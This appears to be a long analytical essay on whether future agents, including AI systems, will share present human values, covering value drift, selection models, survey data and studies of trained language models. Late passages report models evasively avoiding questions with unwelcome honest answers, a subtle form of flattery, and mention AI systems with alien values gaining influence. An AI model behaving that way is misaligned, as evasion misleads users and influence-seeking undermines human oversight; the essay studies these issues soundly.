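# Will future agents share our values? The majority-similarity argument, value drift and selection

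## The argument and the ideas it depends on

The majority-similarity argument is an argument for optimism about the very long-run future. An agent is anything that pursues aims, such as a person, an organisation or a machine that makes decisions. The argument starts from the fact that agents come from other agents, as when parents raise children or engineers build machines, and new agents tend to resemble their makers. If that resemblance persists across generations, most of the agents who ever live may want roughly what people want now, and a world they control should turn out well by present standards.

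The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the main optimistic statement in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). Brian Tomasik took up the question in *The Future of Darwinism* (2013), and in *On Value Drift* (2018) the economist Robin Hanson approached it through the history of changing values. Katja Grace, who studies the long-run effects of AI, has also raised it.

Whether future agents will share our values affects what to work on now. Neil Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, points out that people who expect a good future have more reason to guard against extinction, while those who do not expect one have more reason to guard against futures that contain suffering on a vast scale. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, writes that if values keep mutating, the values someone spreads today may turn into something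 else within thousands or millions of years, so the effort will have no predictable effect.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Earlier agents make future agents, and future agents resemble their makers in values.
2. The likeness lasts over many steps.
3. Competition does not favour values foreign to ours.
4. The values that agents are now passing on are broadly ours.

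So most future agents will share our values.

5. Agents who share our values make a good world.

So the future will probably be good.

None of the writers above defends the majority-similarity argument in exactly this form. Christiano comes closest. Crawford reconstructs his reasoning as three premises: people who care most about the future will have outsized influence over it, their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's own, and a future shaped by people with his values will be good by his standards. Christiano bases the first premise on the claim that natural selection favours patience, so he does not need the holders of good values to be a majority today. The majority-similarity argument is simpler, since it starts from such a majority and requires only that it persist.

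The argument has five premises, so each must be very likely for it to show that the future will probably be good. Suppose each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it. All five then hold with a probability of about 33%. The chance of a good future is at least that high, since the future might also go well for some unrelated reason. But for the argument alone to establish even odds of a good future, each premise would need a probability of about 87%. Christiano was less sure than that of at least one step. A commenter listed assumptions he had left unstated, among them that people would soon manage to build systems with stable values and would succeed in giving them altruistic ones. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence and that he had not addressed this. He expected people to handle it, but said that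 by "expect" he meant a probability above 50%, not 90%.

### Values, and what it is to share them

An agent's values are the things it wants for their own sake, not as a means to something else. Christiano gives the example of one agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people and another that wants to fill it with copies of itself. Each has reason to survive, gather resources and keep the other from expanding unchecked, so the two might behave in much the same way for a long time, even though they share only the means to their goals. Similar behavior is therefore poor evidence for step 1, which concerns what agents want in the end.

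"Sharing values" has at least three readings. On the strictest, two agents share values only if they want the same state of the world, for the same reasons and with the same priorities. This is rarer than it seems, because even agents who are exactly alike can have different aims. A selfish parent may raise an equally selfish child, but each wants comfort for themselves. The child has inherited the parent's kind of value but not the parent's aim. A long line of perfect copies could all be selfish in this way, with none after the first caring about what the first one wanted.

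A looser reading requires only overlapping aims. For example, an agent that cares about human welfare and wilderness and another that cares about human welfare and art would both promote welfare. Overlap comes in degrees, so two people could agree on every fact about their descendants and still disagree about whether the overlap is enough to count as sharing their values. Christiano expected a mixture of humanity's long-term interests to be worse than his own values, as judged by those values, by "perhaps a factor of 10, probably not a factor of 1000". He counts that as a modest loss, but a reader who thinks that losing nine tenths of the attainable value is a disaster could accept his estimate and reject his optimism. More generally, Hanson argues that long-run drift looks dire if the worth a person places on other values falls off quickly as those values get further from the person's own,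 but may not be very disturbing if it falls off slowly.

The weakest reading requires only compatible aims. A beekeeper and an astronomer want different things, but neither interferes with the other. Hanson's title *Seek Peace, Not Values* points towards this kind of relation. His post quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who reasons that superintelligent systems which share our values could presumably ensure that the outcome accords with those values. Chalmers's inference requires values that at least overlap, because agents with merely compatible aims might leave us alone but would have no reason of their own to bring about what we care about. Compatibility also depends on circumstances. If the astronomer later needs the beekeeper's meadow for a telescope, peace between them will depend on law or bargaining.

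The argument is strongest if sharing values means having overlapping aims. If it meant having identical aims, steps 1 to 4 would be nearly impossible to defend, because even siblings don't have identical aims. Requiring only compatible aims would make the early steps easier to defend, but step 5 would lose most of its support. It would be invalid to establish compatibility in the early steps and then assume overlap at the end.

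### Whose values count as "ours"

"Our values" can mean the speaker's own values, those of educated people today, or humanity's. Christiano is open about judging the future by his own values, and he says that his impressions of what other people want come mostly from academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical. Crawford notes that anyone who argues from their own values and hopes to persuade readers must think the argument works for the readers' values too.

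A reader might believe that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. If "our" values are this reader's, step 4 looks false, since most of the people now raising children and building institutions disagree. If "our" values are humanity's, step 4 is almost true by definition, because whatever humans pass on is a human value. But step 5 then becomes doubtful for this reader, who has no assurance that a world built on average human values would treat animals better than the present one does. Widening "our" therefore makes step 4 more plausible and step 5 less so. Reading "our" values as educated opinion falls between the two, but educated people are a small share of those who pass values on, and their opinion changes within a lifetime.

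Humanity's values are not a single set either. Crawford lists religious and political fanatics and ethnic supremacists among the people who have a vision of the future and would work to bring it about. A successor could closely resemble the human who made it and still be a catastrophe in the view of nearly everyone else.

Christiano narrows the gap between "mine" and "humanity's" by giving most weight to the parts of his values that depend least on accidents. He prefers values that come from his biological identity to those that come from his childhood, and prefers both to those that come from his current blood sugar. The parts that get the most weight this way are often ones that other people share. I don't think everyone has to accept this argument, though.

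 Someone who prizes exactly the convictions that set them apart from others gets no comfort from it.

### Headcount and influence

The conclusion that "most" future agents will share our values suggests that such agents will dominate the future. They might dominate by headcount or by influence (their share of control over resources and decisions), and the two can differ greatly.

In a population of 100 agents, 90 might share our values but together control only 5% of resources and decisions, while the other 10 control 95%. Our values would then be held by a large majority but have little influence. Each of the 90 would control about 0.06% of the total and each of the 10 would control 9.5%, roughly 170 times as much. Crawford treats a group's influence as its number of members multiplied by their average influence, which gives 5% for the large group and 95% for the small one. If each agent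 uses the resources it controls, about 5% of resources will go to the things we care about, or possibly none if the 10 can overrule the rest.

A vote would matter here only because it would change who has influence. If the 90 could outvote the 10 and enforce the result, they would control far more than 5% of decisions, and this would be a different case from the one described. Hanson traces outcomes to actors' preferences, their power and the constraints of the physical world, so headcount affects who decides only to the extent that it gives a group power.

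Copying makes headcount an even worse guide to influence. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, considers digital minds that might easily copy themselves. If one such mind makes a thousand copies and divides its existing resources among them, a thousand more minds hold its values, but those values gain no influence. Headcount still matters to how good the world is, because each copy may have a life that goes well or badly. But the argument's first conclusion is about who makes decisions, not about their results.

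So the conclusion has to be about influence to support step 5. It may also be stronger than step 5 requires. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith assumes only that good futures require "at least some decent empowerment of agents optimizing for good values", which could mean much less than half of the influence.

### Why likeness does not preserve a majority

The mix of values in a population can change even if no agent changes its values and every successor has the same values as its maker, because some agents may leave more successors than others. Suppose 80 of 100 agents share our values and 20 do not. At each step, every agent that shares our values leaves one successor, and every other agent leaves five. After one step, 80 agents share our values and 100 do not. After two steps the count is 80 to 500, and after three it is 80 to 2,500, so about 3% of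 the population shares our values.

The argument therefore needs step 3, on competition, as well as step 1, on likeness. A smaller difference in the number of successors can cause the same problem. If minority agents leave on average only 10% more successors per generation than majority agents, they overtake an 80% majority after 15 generations. With a 1% advantage, this takes 140 generations, which is 3,500 years for humans with 25-year generations and 140 years for machines that replace themselves every year.

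Crawford uses a standard equation from evolutionary game theory, the replicator equation, to describe this kind of change:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population in group i, fᵢ is the rate at which that group propagates, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share grows when the group propagates faster than average and shrinks when it propagates more slowly. In the example, the average agent leaves 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 successors. Each majority agent leaves one, so the majority's share falls from 80% to 0.8/1.8, or about 44%.

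Values can propagate through conversion as well as through having children, because Crawford allows the later population to consist of the same agents with changed opinions. He also shows how to apply the model to influence instead of headcount, by weighting each person by their influence. In the example, if the 80 begin with 80% of resources and every maker divides its holdings equally among its successors, our values lose the majority by headcount but keep 80% of the influence. They would lose influence to a rival group whose resources grew faster. Crawford admits that this change makes the whole model depend on a rate of propagation that is very hard to estimate.

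*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) contains a similar formal result. It models a population of AI systems after humans no longer control which of them survive. If the fastest-growing type is present, the population converges on it, whatever mix of types human control had established. If that type is absent, selection cannot produce it unless new types enter.

The proviso connects step 2 to step 3. Selection could not change a population that agreed completely and copied itself without error. But a rare copying error can matter a great deal when competition multiplies it. If one copy in 100 is faulty, and it and its descendants leave five successors each while members of the other 99 lineages leave one each, then after three generations the faulty lineage has 125 members and the others have 99 in total.

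A majority can also disappear without competition if successors don't always share their predecessors' values. In the earlier example, agents with our values start with an 80–20 majority. If every agent leaves exactly one successor, and at each step 1% of the successors of agents with our values want something else while none switch the other way, the share with our values falls below half after 47 steps.

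The distinction between likeness and selection also applies to existing AI. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have absorbed many human values. The paper also warns that if AI agents came to be selected for their ability to grow and reproduce independently, they could evolve values that conflict with human ones. Both claims can be true, because where an agent's values come from does not determine which values would spread under selection.

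### How values change, and how they might stop changing

Value drift is change in the values of an agent, lineage or society that its earlier values would not have approved. For example, a person's values have drifted if they prized sobriety but became an addict and stopped minding. If a person wants above all to find out what is right, changing their mind after careful thought is not drift, because their earlier self would have endorsed the change. Hanson uses the term more broadly, and includes among its causes competition and random shifts in who holds influence, as well as changes within individual minds and across a whole culture.

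Selection is a change in the mix of values that occurs because agents with some values survive, multiply or gain resources faster than others. In the population where 20 agents leave five successors each, selection alone changes the mix, because every lineage keeps its values.

Goal preservation means that an agent or civilisation keeps its values from changing against its will. Tomasik makes an exception for changes it approves of based on its current goals, so a civilisation can preserve its goals and still learn.

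Lock-in is a state in which the values that steer a civilisation stay fixed for a very long time. Those values could be anyone's, and the timing of lock-in can determine whose they are. In the same population, lock-in at the start would keep our values at 80%, while lock-in three steps later would keep them at 3%.

Reflective convergence happens when agents who start with different values think them through and arrive at the same ones. If it happened, strangers could come to share our values even if they were nothing like their makers. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, rejects two familiar reasons for expecting such convergence: the moral agreement that exists today and the moral progress of the past.

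An evolutionary future, in Assadi's term, is one that competition between actors pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Competition can do this by changing what actors want or which actors are on top. By this definition, an evolutionary future could be good or bad. Our side can also lose without the future being evolutionary. When the 20 overtake the 80, for example, a fifth of the original population may have got exactly the future it wanted. That outcome would become an evolutionary future if the pressure to leave many successors then removed everything else the winners had cared about.

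Tomasik distinguishes a shift in the shares of existing values from a change in the values themselves. He grants that if the competing values stay fixed, a value's expected share of control in the far future is roughly proportional to its share of power now, even if events are unpredictable. But if new values have replaced most of today's in a thousand years, a large share of power now no longer implies a large expected share later.

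## How human values pass between generations, and how they drift

Human families are the longest-running case of agents making other agents, and children's values resemble their parents' only fairly weakly. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano writes that people can expand their influence only by creating "very lossy copies". A person who cared about the far future would want descendants with the same values. Even someone who mainly valued freedom of choice would want their children to value it too, because otherwise the freedom might last only one generation. But parents can't ensure this. Each generation starts with a fresh set of values, and Christiano thinks our ancestors' values have only a very indirect effect on the world today.

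He sees the same problem in organisations. A donor might, for example, set up a foundation to protect wetlands. The foundation can grow only by hiring, and the people it hires strongly influence what it does. After several rounds of hiring, its working priorities will be closer to those of the people available for such jobs than to the donor's.

Lossy copying also limits selection, which, as Christiano points out, can act only on traits that pass reliably from one generation to the next. If patient people have more children than others, but their children are no more patient than anyone else's, patience won't spread. So lossy copying weakens the first two steps of the majority-similarity argument, that successors resemble their makers and that the resemblance lasts, but partly protects the third step, on competition.

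### What parents and children have in common

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues used a large German household survey to measure how similar children's attitudes to risk and trust were to their parents', in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes* (2008; final version 2012). They had answers from 3,751 people and both of their parents. The children were 25 years old on average, and about 40% lived apart from their parents. Participants rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and answered three questions about how far they trusted people.

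The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. When one parent was one standard deviation more willing to take risks, the child was about 0.16 standard deviations more willing, or about 0.32 when both parents were. So if both parents are more willing to take risks than 84% of their generation, their child will typically be more willing than about 63% of their own generation. The estimates hardly changed when the researchers allowed for age, height, income, religion and region.

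Children also resembled their parents in quite specific ways. Parents who were more cautious with money than with driving tended to have children with the same pattern. For trust, the mother's attitude mattered more than the father's.

Neither attitude is strictly a value, though. Willingness to take risks concerns how people pursue their aims, and trust is largely a belief about others. Political attitudes are closer to values. ICPSR's *Passing political views to the next generation* describes a 2026 study by Clinton Jenkins, who used a multi-generational US panel that began with over 1,600 high school seniors. Parents whose views were consistently liberal or consistently conservative were significantly more likely to pass them on than parents with less consistent views. This only partly helps the majority-similarity argument, because consistency has nothing to do with whether the views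 are good. *Facilitators of intergenerational similarity in social and political attitudes*, which uses Belgian data, notes that parents and adolescents are less alike than researchers first theorised, and that the similarity varies by attitude.

A correlation between parents' and children's values also doesn't show that parents passed their values on. In PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children*, Pete Hatemi of Penn State University complains that researchers have simply treated such correlations as evidence of transmission. *Parent–Child Value Similarity* (2020) distinguishes four ways parents and children can come to have similar values: parents influence children, children influence parents, the two share genes, and similar surroundings shape them both.

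Dohmen and colleagues partly tested the last of these by randomly matching children with other parents from the same region, 500 times. The random pairs were slightly alike, but much less so than real families, so living in the same region explains only a small part of the likeness. They did not try to separate genes from imitation or deliberate teaching. The source matters because a likeness that comes from shared surroundings will fade when those surroundings change, and engineered successors won't inherit one that comes from genes.

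### Why a family's values fade faster than a society's

A simple model shows what this much likeness implies over many generations:

child = m + r(parent − m) + noise

Here m is the population average and r is the fraction of the parents' deviation from that average that the child keeps. The noise is everything else that makes the child different. If r is 0.3, the descendants of a family that starts one standard deviation from the average are, on average, 0.3 standard deviations away after one generation and 0.09 after two. After ten generations, or about 250 years, their average deviation is about 0.000006 of its original size.

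| r | Deviation left after 1 generation | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 2.7% | 0.0006% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 22% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 73% | 35% |

A value of 0.3 is close to the German result for two parents who deviate equally, but it is high for a single line of descent, because the child of two unusual parents will usually have a less unusual partner. Dohmen and colleagues found that couples resemble each other, even when newly married, with a coefficient of 0.24 for attitudes to risk. So if someone is one standard deviation above the mean, their partner will on average be about 0.24 standard deviations above it, and their child about 0.16 × 1.24, or 0.2.

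The true value of r may also be higher than the survey suggests, because people answer survey questions inconsistently, which makes families look less alike than they are. But even if r were 0.6, less than 1% of a family's deviation would remain after ten generations. If r were 0.9, the deviation would take 44 generations, or 1,100 years, to fall below 1% of its original size.

Values stay varied in this model. When r is 0.3, parents account for 9% of the differences between people, and the other 91% arises anew in each generation. So someone with rare values today could have just as many like-minded people in a thousand years, but most of them would be other people's descendants.

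The model also lets us quantify Christiano's point about selection. Suppose people who hold some value strongly have more children, so that the average parent, counted once for each child, is 0.1 standard deviations above the population average. If r is 0.3, the next generation is only 0.03 standard deviations above m. If the difference in family size then ends, the following generation is 0.009 above m.

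So the likeness between parents and children does very little to preserve values over long periods. A society's common values last only if m is stable, which the model assumes.

A country can also contain several communities, each with its own m. Dohmen and colleagues found that the average attitude in a child's region predicted the child's attitude after controlling for the parents' attitudes. This also held among children still living at home, who presumably hadn't chosen their region. The paper cites a finding by Guiso and others (2006) that people's trust is related to the level of trust in the country their ancestors came from. Family likeness alone is unlikely to explain such a link over many generations, because with an r of 0.3 great-grandchildren keep less than 3% of a family's deviation. Communities that keep their own averages could explain it better. Dohmen and colleagues suggest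 that regional influence is part of the explanation, since ethnic groups often cluster in the same places.

Step 2 of the majority-similarity argument therefore requires more than children resembling their parents, because the values that persist are mostly those of the community.

### How a society's average moves

Suppose m moves at random by 0.1 standard deviations each generation, independently of earlier moves. Some moves cancel out, so the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of generations. After 100 generations, or 2,500 years, it is 1 standard deviation. Someone with today's average values would then be fairly unusual, with about 84% of people on one side of them. After 10,000 generations it is 10 standard deviations, and practically nobody would have values close to today's average. If every move went in the same direction, m would move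 that far in only 100 generations.

Values can change randomly through luck in who copies whom. Suppose each member of a new generation copies the values of a randomly chosen member of the previous one, and no value is more attractive than another. A value that 80% of people hold has an expected share of 80% in the next generation, but its actual share will be slightly higher or lower. These small changes add up until everyone holds the same value. If the copying continues for long enough after that, everyone's value traces back to a single member of the original population. Each original member is equally likely to be that person, so a value's chance of taking over equals its initial share. If 80% of people initially held our values, those values would have an 80% chance of becoming universal and a 20% chance of vanishing.

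The number of generations before one value takes over by chance is of the same order as the population size. In an isolated village of 100 people, an 80% share typically moves by 4 percentage points per generation, and one value takes over after about 100 generations. In a population of 8 billion, the share typically moves by less than a thousandth of a percentage point per generation, and one value takes over after about 8 billion generations, or 200 billion years. Luck matters more if everyone copies a small number of prominent people. If everyone copies 1,000 randomly chosen people, the share typically moves by about 1.3 percentage points per generation, but takeover still takes about 1,000 generations.

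In a large population, therefore, events and fashions that affect many people at once matter much more than luck in copying. A war or a new religion can push millions of people the same way, so the effects don't cancel out. Dohmen and colleagues cite work by Fernández and others (2004) that explains part of the rise in American women's employment this way: World War II changed attitudes to women and work, and parents passed the new attitudes on. Because r is low, a change like this lasts only if it reaches enough people to move m.

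### Forty years of survey evidence

Surveys show that m moves, and moves differently in different places. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries that took part in the World Values Survey more than once between 1981 and 2022. They put the answers to 40 questions about values on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and measured how widely the averages differed in each round of the survey.

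Differences between countries grew on 27 of the 40 questions. They grew most on questions about individual freedom and obedience to the group. The spread between countries rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children.

In the survey's first round in each country, for example, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the latest round, the figures were 18% and 49%. The average Australian rating of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74, while the average Pakistani rating rose only from 0.10 to 0.15.

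The Australian change was more than three times as fast as the 0.1 standard deviations per generation in the random-walk example. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so a rise of 0.29 is at least 0.58 standard deviations, and it took about forty years at most. But divorce is one of the seven questions on which countries diverged most, so most values probably changed more slowly.

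Changes in which countries took part don't explain the divergence. It also appears among the 18 countries that joined at least five rounds, and among 33 countries with data from each of the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. On the seven questions that diverged most, the divergence grew mainly in the first five rounds and levelled off in the last three. Neighbouring countries also became more alike over the period.

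Support for liberal values rose in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but stayed roughly stable in Africa and Asia. This counts against one hopeful version of the majority-similarity argument. Some modernisation theorists expected globalisation to spread liberal values everywhere, in which case a Western liberal could expect the rest of the world to adopt them, whatever happened within families.

Forty years is less than two generations, though. The survey also can't show whether Australians changed their minds about divorce for reasons their younger selves would have accepted, so it can't distinguish learning from value drift.

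### Early mammals and the Copernican argument

Over much longer periods, the only evidence comes from evolution. Tomasik asks readers to imagine a small mammal, living 50 million years ago, that can do science. It studies its ancestors since the extinction of the dinosaurs, finds that tails have been getting longer (a trend Tomasik made up), and concludes that this will continue. He compares the mammal with people today who see a few centuries of declining cruelty and widening moral concern and expect a compassionate future. He suggests that both trends may turn out to be minor episodes. He thinks our descendants' values could plausibly differ from ours as much as ours differ from those of early mammals.

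He supports this with a Copernican argument, named after the astronomer who argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe. Life has existed on Earth for billions of years, in an enormous number of forms, so it would be very surprising if humans of the 21st century happened to have the values that last for billions of years more. Tomasik compares believing this to believing that you are the smartest person alive, which is true of somebody but false for almost everyone who believes it.

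This is a good reason to start with a low probability that our values will last, but evidence about our situation could raise it. No earlier species had a way to deliberately make its values permanent, but humans or their successors might acquire one. Tomasik accepts that values may eventually become locked in, but replies that they could drift so much first that the values preserved would be almost completely alien to us.

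The comparison with mammals also gives some support to the opposing view, that values can persist. Mammals 50 million years ago nursed their young and sought food, warmth and safety, and humans still do. Much has changed since then, but some basic motives have lasted through millions of generations because they are part of how mammals live.

Tomasik concedes a similar point about humans. Cultural universals (features that all known societies share) show that some core principles have been stable, and he thinks this is partly because human brains are alike and evolve slowly. Even a weak biological influence could greatly limit drift. Suppose m still moves at random by 0.1 standard deviations in each generation, but human nature also pulls it back by 1% of its distance from some fixed point. The typical distance from that point then levels off at about 0.7 standard deviations, whereas without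 the pull it would reach 10 after 10,000 generations.

The reply from biology applies only while successors have human brains, and Tomasik expects the goals of computer systems to be much easier to edit. It also covers only the values that human nature supports. Someone who cares about strangers on the other side of the world, or about farm animals, may owe those concerns more to recent culture than to biology. If so, a pull back towards human nature would move successors away from that person's values.

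### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks a pull of this kind is already at work. In *Our Big Oops* (2025), he argues that humanity owes its success to natural selection among cultures, and that this process has broken down. It needs enough different cultures, and strong enough selection between them, to keep up with how fast cultures and their surroundings change.

According to Hanson, the world three hundred years ago had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures that were reluctant to change. War, famine and disease were common, and when one culture adopted harmful customs, its neighbours soon replaced it. He argues that nation states have since absorbed the peasant cultures, and the world's elites have come to share a single culture. Cultures now rarely die because of peace and wealth, while activists push for large changes that have little to do with survival.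 He concludes that shared values are drifting into maladaptive forms, which make a culture less likely to survive and spread. His main example is falling fertility.

In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), Hanson counts a change as drift if it has neither of two causes: a programme that selection produced long ago, such as a built-in tendency to behave differently when resources are plentiful, or one culture outcompeting another. There is no particular reason to expect drift to help a culture survive, and Hanson guesses that a thousand such changes together would do harm.

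Hanson draws an analogy with companies. Company cultures tend to decay, even though managers can dismiss almost anyone and could make a great deal of money by keeping the culture healthy. Industries improve mainly because better firms replace worse ones. National cultures have no manager with such power, and they are rarely replaced. The analogy makes drift plausible, but Hanson warns that it may not hold for whole societies.

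Hanson expects drift to be partly a random movement away from customs that used to work and partly a predictable return to human nature. He suggests that farming cultures trained people in self-control, hard work and religion, and that as selection weakens, people are going back to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and promiscuity and less war. Having fewer children is part of the same change. Hanson claims only that these changes make a culture less likely to last, and readers will disagree about which of them are losses.

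In his account, this drift affects norms that people can't easily change on their own, such as those about marriage or the status of parents. Technologies and working practices don't drift in this way, because businesses can try out new ones separately and the failures disappear quickly.

Hanson says that differences in fertility are the main form of selection left, and that they take centuries to have much effect. He notes that insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) have been doubling in number about every twenty years. At that rate, a group of 300,000 would grow to nearly 10 billion in 300 years. Hanson expects such groups to dominate the world eventually, then become rich and peaceful and start to drift themselves.

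If Hanson is right, the majority-similarity argument has a problem whether selection is strong or weak. Strong selection prevents a culture's values from drifting, but it preserves whatever values help the culture survive, which may not be the ones its members care about most. That puts step 3 in doubt. Weak selection gives people more freedom to live by other values, but nothing in Hanson's account prevents those values from drifting, which puts step 2 in doubt.

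### Objections to Hanson

The survey evidence fits badly with the idea of a single world culture. In *World Value Drift*, Hanson calls the growing differences that Jackson and Medvedev found "mildly good news", because the rest of the world isn't following the rich West. But he thinks there is still far too little variety, and that the differences have little to do with fertility. He also thinks elites everywhere are probably closer to the Western trend, and that other people tend to follow elites in the end. This may be true, but Jackson and Medvedev compared national averages, which can't show it. Those averages mostly moved apart over four decades, so the claim that they will later come together needs its own evidence.

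A more basic doubt is that culture may not evolve by natural selection as Hanson assumes. In *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017), Daniel Nettle says he has been repeatedly drawn to the idea that cultural change is a Darwinian process, and repeatedly disappointed by it. He notes that the idea is about forty years old and still meets with scepticism. If past cultures lasted mainly because people judged that their customs worked, weaker selection would do less damage than Hanson fears.

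*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay that followed an interview with Hanson, accepts much of his diagnosis but doubts his forecast. Hanson predicts that a shrinking population will nearly halt innovation and that civilisation will decline. He relies partly on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says that his results are not a forecast. The essay also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, who argue that universities and research institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. This dispute matters a great deal for whether civilisation declines, but much less for whether our values last, since values can drift in a society that keeps innovating.

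Another critic, in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace liberal societies because they have more children, selection among cultures is working as it should. The losses Hanson mentions, such as those of liberal norms and rapid innovation, are losses by the standards of the culture that disappears. Hanson agreed in the comments, replying that people value things about their culture that its replacement would destroy, much as Romans who loved Rome had reason to prevent its fall. He takes the outside view so that people can see the threat, and adds that the fall of such a global culture would do widespread damage.

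The critic is right that this concern comes from inside one culture, but so does the question of whether future agents will share our values. Someone who holds liberal values loses the same thing whether selection has failed or succeeded.

The Amish are less certain to keep their values as they spread. Their numbers can double every twenty years only if most of their children stay. Children who leave join a population with a different m, and with an r of 0.3 their families would lose most of what set them apart within a generation or two. Staying separate is easier for a small group than for most of humanity. One commenter on the post suggests that a much larger Amish population might rediscover liberal values, and that the liberal groups might split off and become the majority.

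## Whether designed minds take on their makers' values

One reason parents pass on their values poorly is that they don't design their children. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano (2014) treats this as a quirk of biology. Human biology is one of the most powerful technologies on Earth, but people inherited it from evolution, understand it poorly and can barely alter it. Christiano expects people to have far more control over technologies they develop themselves. He therefore thinks the owners or predecessors of machine intelligences can "probably, eventually" determine the machines' values directly, and he bases a model of lasting influence on this assumption.

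If he is right, a donor who wants to protect wetlands could order an AI manager that wants exactly what the donor wants, instead of hiring whoever is available. Once the technology stopped changing much, copies of that manager could run the foundation indefinitely. In a comment that Tomasik quotes, Christiano says that such an AI avoids "agency costs", the losses that arise when employees have aims of their own. In the model of family likeness, an exact copy has an r of 1 and no noise, so the resemblance doesn't fade from one generation to the next. Step 1 of the majority-similarity argument, that successors resemble their makers, would then be much more likely to hold for machines than for children.

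The same transition could also make step 1 false. Christiano warns that influence might shift during it, perhaps largely to machines with alien values. Some people would welcome such machines as equals, but the machines might not return that tolerance. Tolerance is a human preference, and Christiano sees no more reason to expect it automatically from machines than from bacteria or corporations.

Tomasik worries that because a computer's goals are so easy to edit, advanced AI might speed up value drift unless people make vigorous efforts to preserve those goals. For example, the foundation's next director might give the wetlands manager new goals in an afternoon, which no one can do to a human employee.

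Developers also have less control over a model's values now than a designer could have in principle. They choose data and rewards, train a large language model, and then test it to find out what it has learned, rather than writing values into it line by line.

### What a trained model could resemble

A model could resemble its developer's stated intentions, the human text it learned from, or an earlier model whose output it was trained on. Suppose a company wants a candid assistant, but trains it on text in which people often flatter each other and on answers from an older assistant that avoided taking sides. The new assistant might turn out candid, flattering or evasive. Each outcome would reflect something that went into making it, but the company wanted only candour.

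These kinds of likeness affect the majority-similarity argument differently. An AI system that resembles its developer's intentions has whatever values the developer asked for, which may not match ours. One that resembles human text takes on a mixture of what many people have written, whoever builds it. One that resembles an earlier model keeps that model's faults as well as its virtues, and this kind of likeness would matter most if AI systems came to do most of the work of building their successors.

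### How closely models match what developers intend

Developers usually train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and finally train it on pairs of answers, rewarding it for the kind that raters prefer. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small open models through the last two stages. At intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and used another model to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

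The fine-tuning examples set the models' stances, often very early. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, the probability of a neutral stance rose by 1 point and that of a supportive stance by 15. Such datasets mainly exist to teach models to follow instructions, so a developer who picked one would also have picked a stance on immigration, probably without knowing it.

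The final stage usually changed models' stances less. In standard datasets the preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style and length, and rarely in values, so training on them barely changes a model's stance. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which seems slightly overstated, since one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

They then built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. They used three training methods to reward a Llama model for the supportive answers. DPO raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO left it unchanged, probably because PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A developer might choose between these methods based on cost and so affect a model's values without meaning to.

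Developers can also change values deliberately. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data. The model's political bias fell, and the change carried over to scenarios outside its training. Setting values by design already works to some extent, but the difficulty is that developers also set values they haven't thought about.

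To study what commercial training produces, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten providers choose between two questions or tasks and then carry out the one they chose. Some results are what developers would hope for. The scores imply that models would choose a question with a lot of room for a helpful answer about 76% of the time, and one with a high risk of harm about 33% of the time, when the alternative is an otherwise similar question with a baseline rating.

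The models would choose a question whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome only about 14% of the time. A helpful and honest assistant wouldn't avoid such questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on human approval once produced open flattery and now produces a subtler form, in which models avoid these questions.

The models also avoided tedious work. When the researchers offered two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other, models picked the short version more often for jobs like sorting words than for jobs like inventing metaphors, even when both kinds of job required the same amount of output. The gap was larger in more capable models. It is hard to see why a developer would want this, since many customers use AI for tedious work.

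### Likeness to human text

Developers may consider an aversion to tedium a fault, but many people have it too, and models could have picked it up from human writing. Wang and colleagues couldn't check this because they had neither the models from before fine-tuning nor a human comparison group.

Mazeika and colleagues studied a much wider range of preferences. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked which outcome each model preferred. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of sets, so their choices came close to a single consistent ranking.

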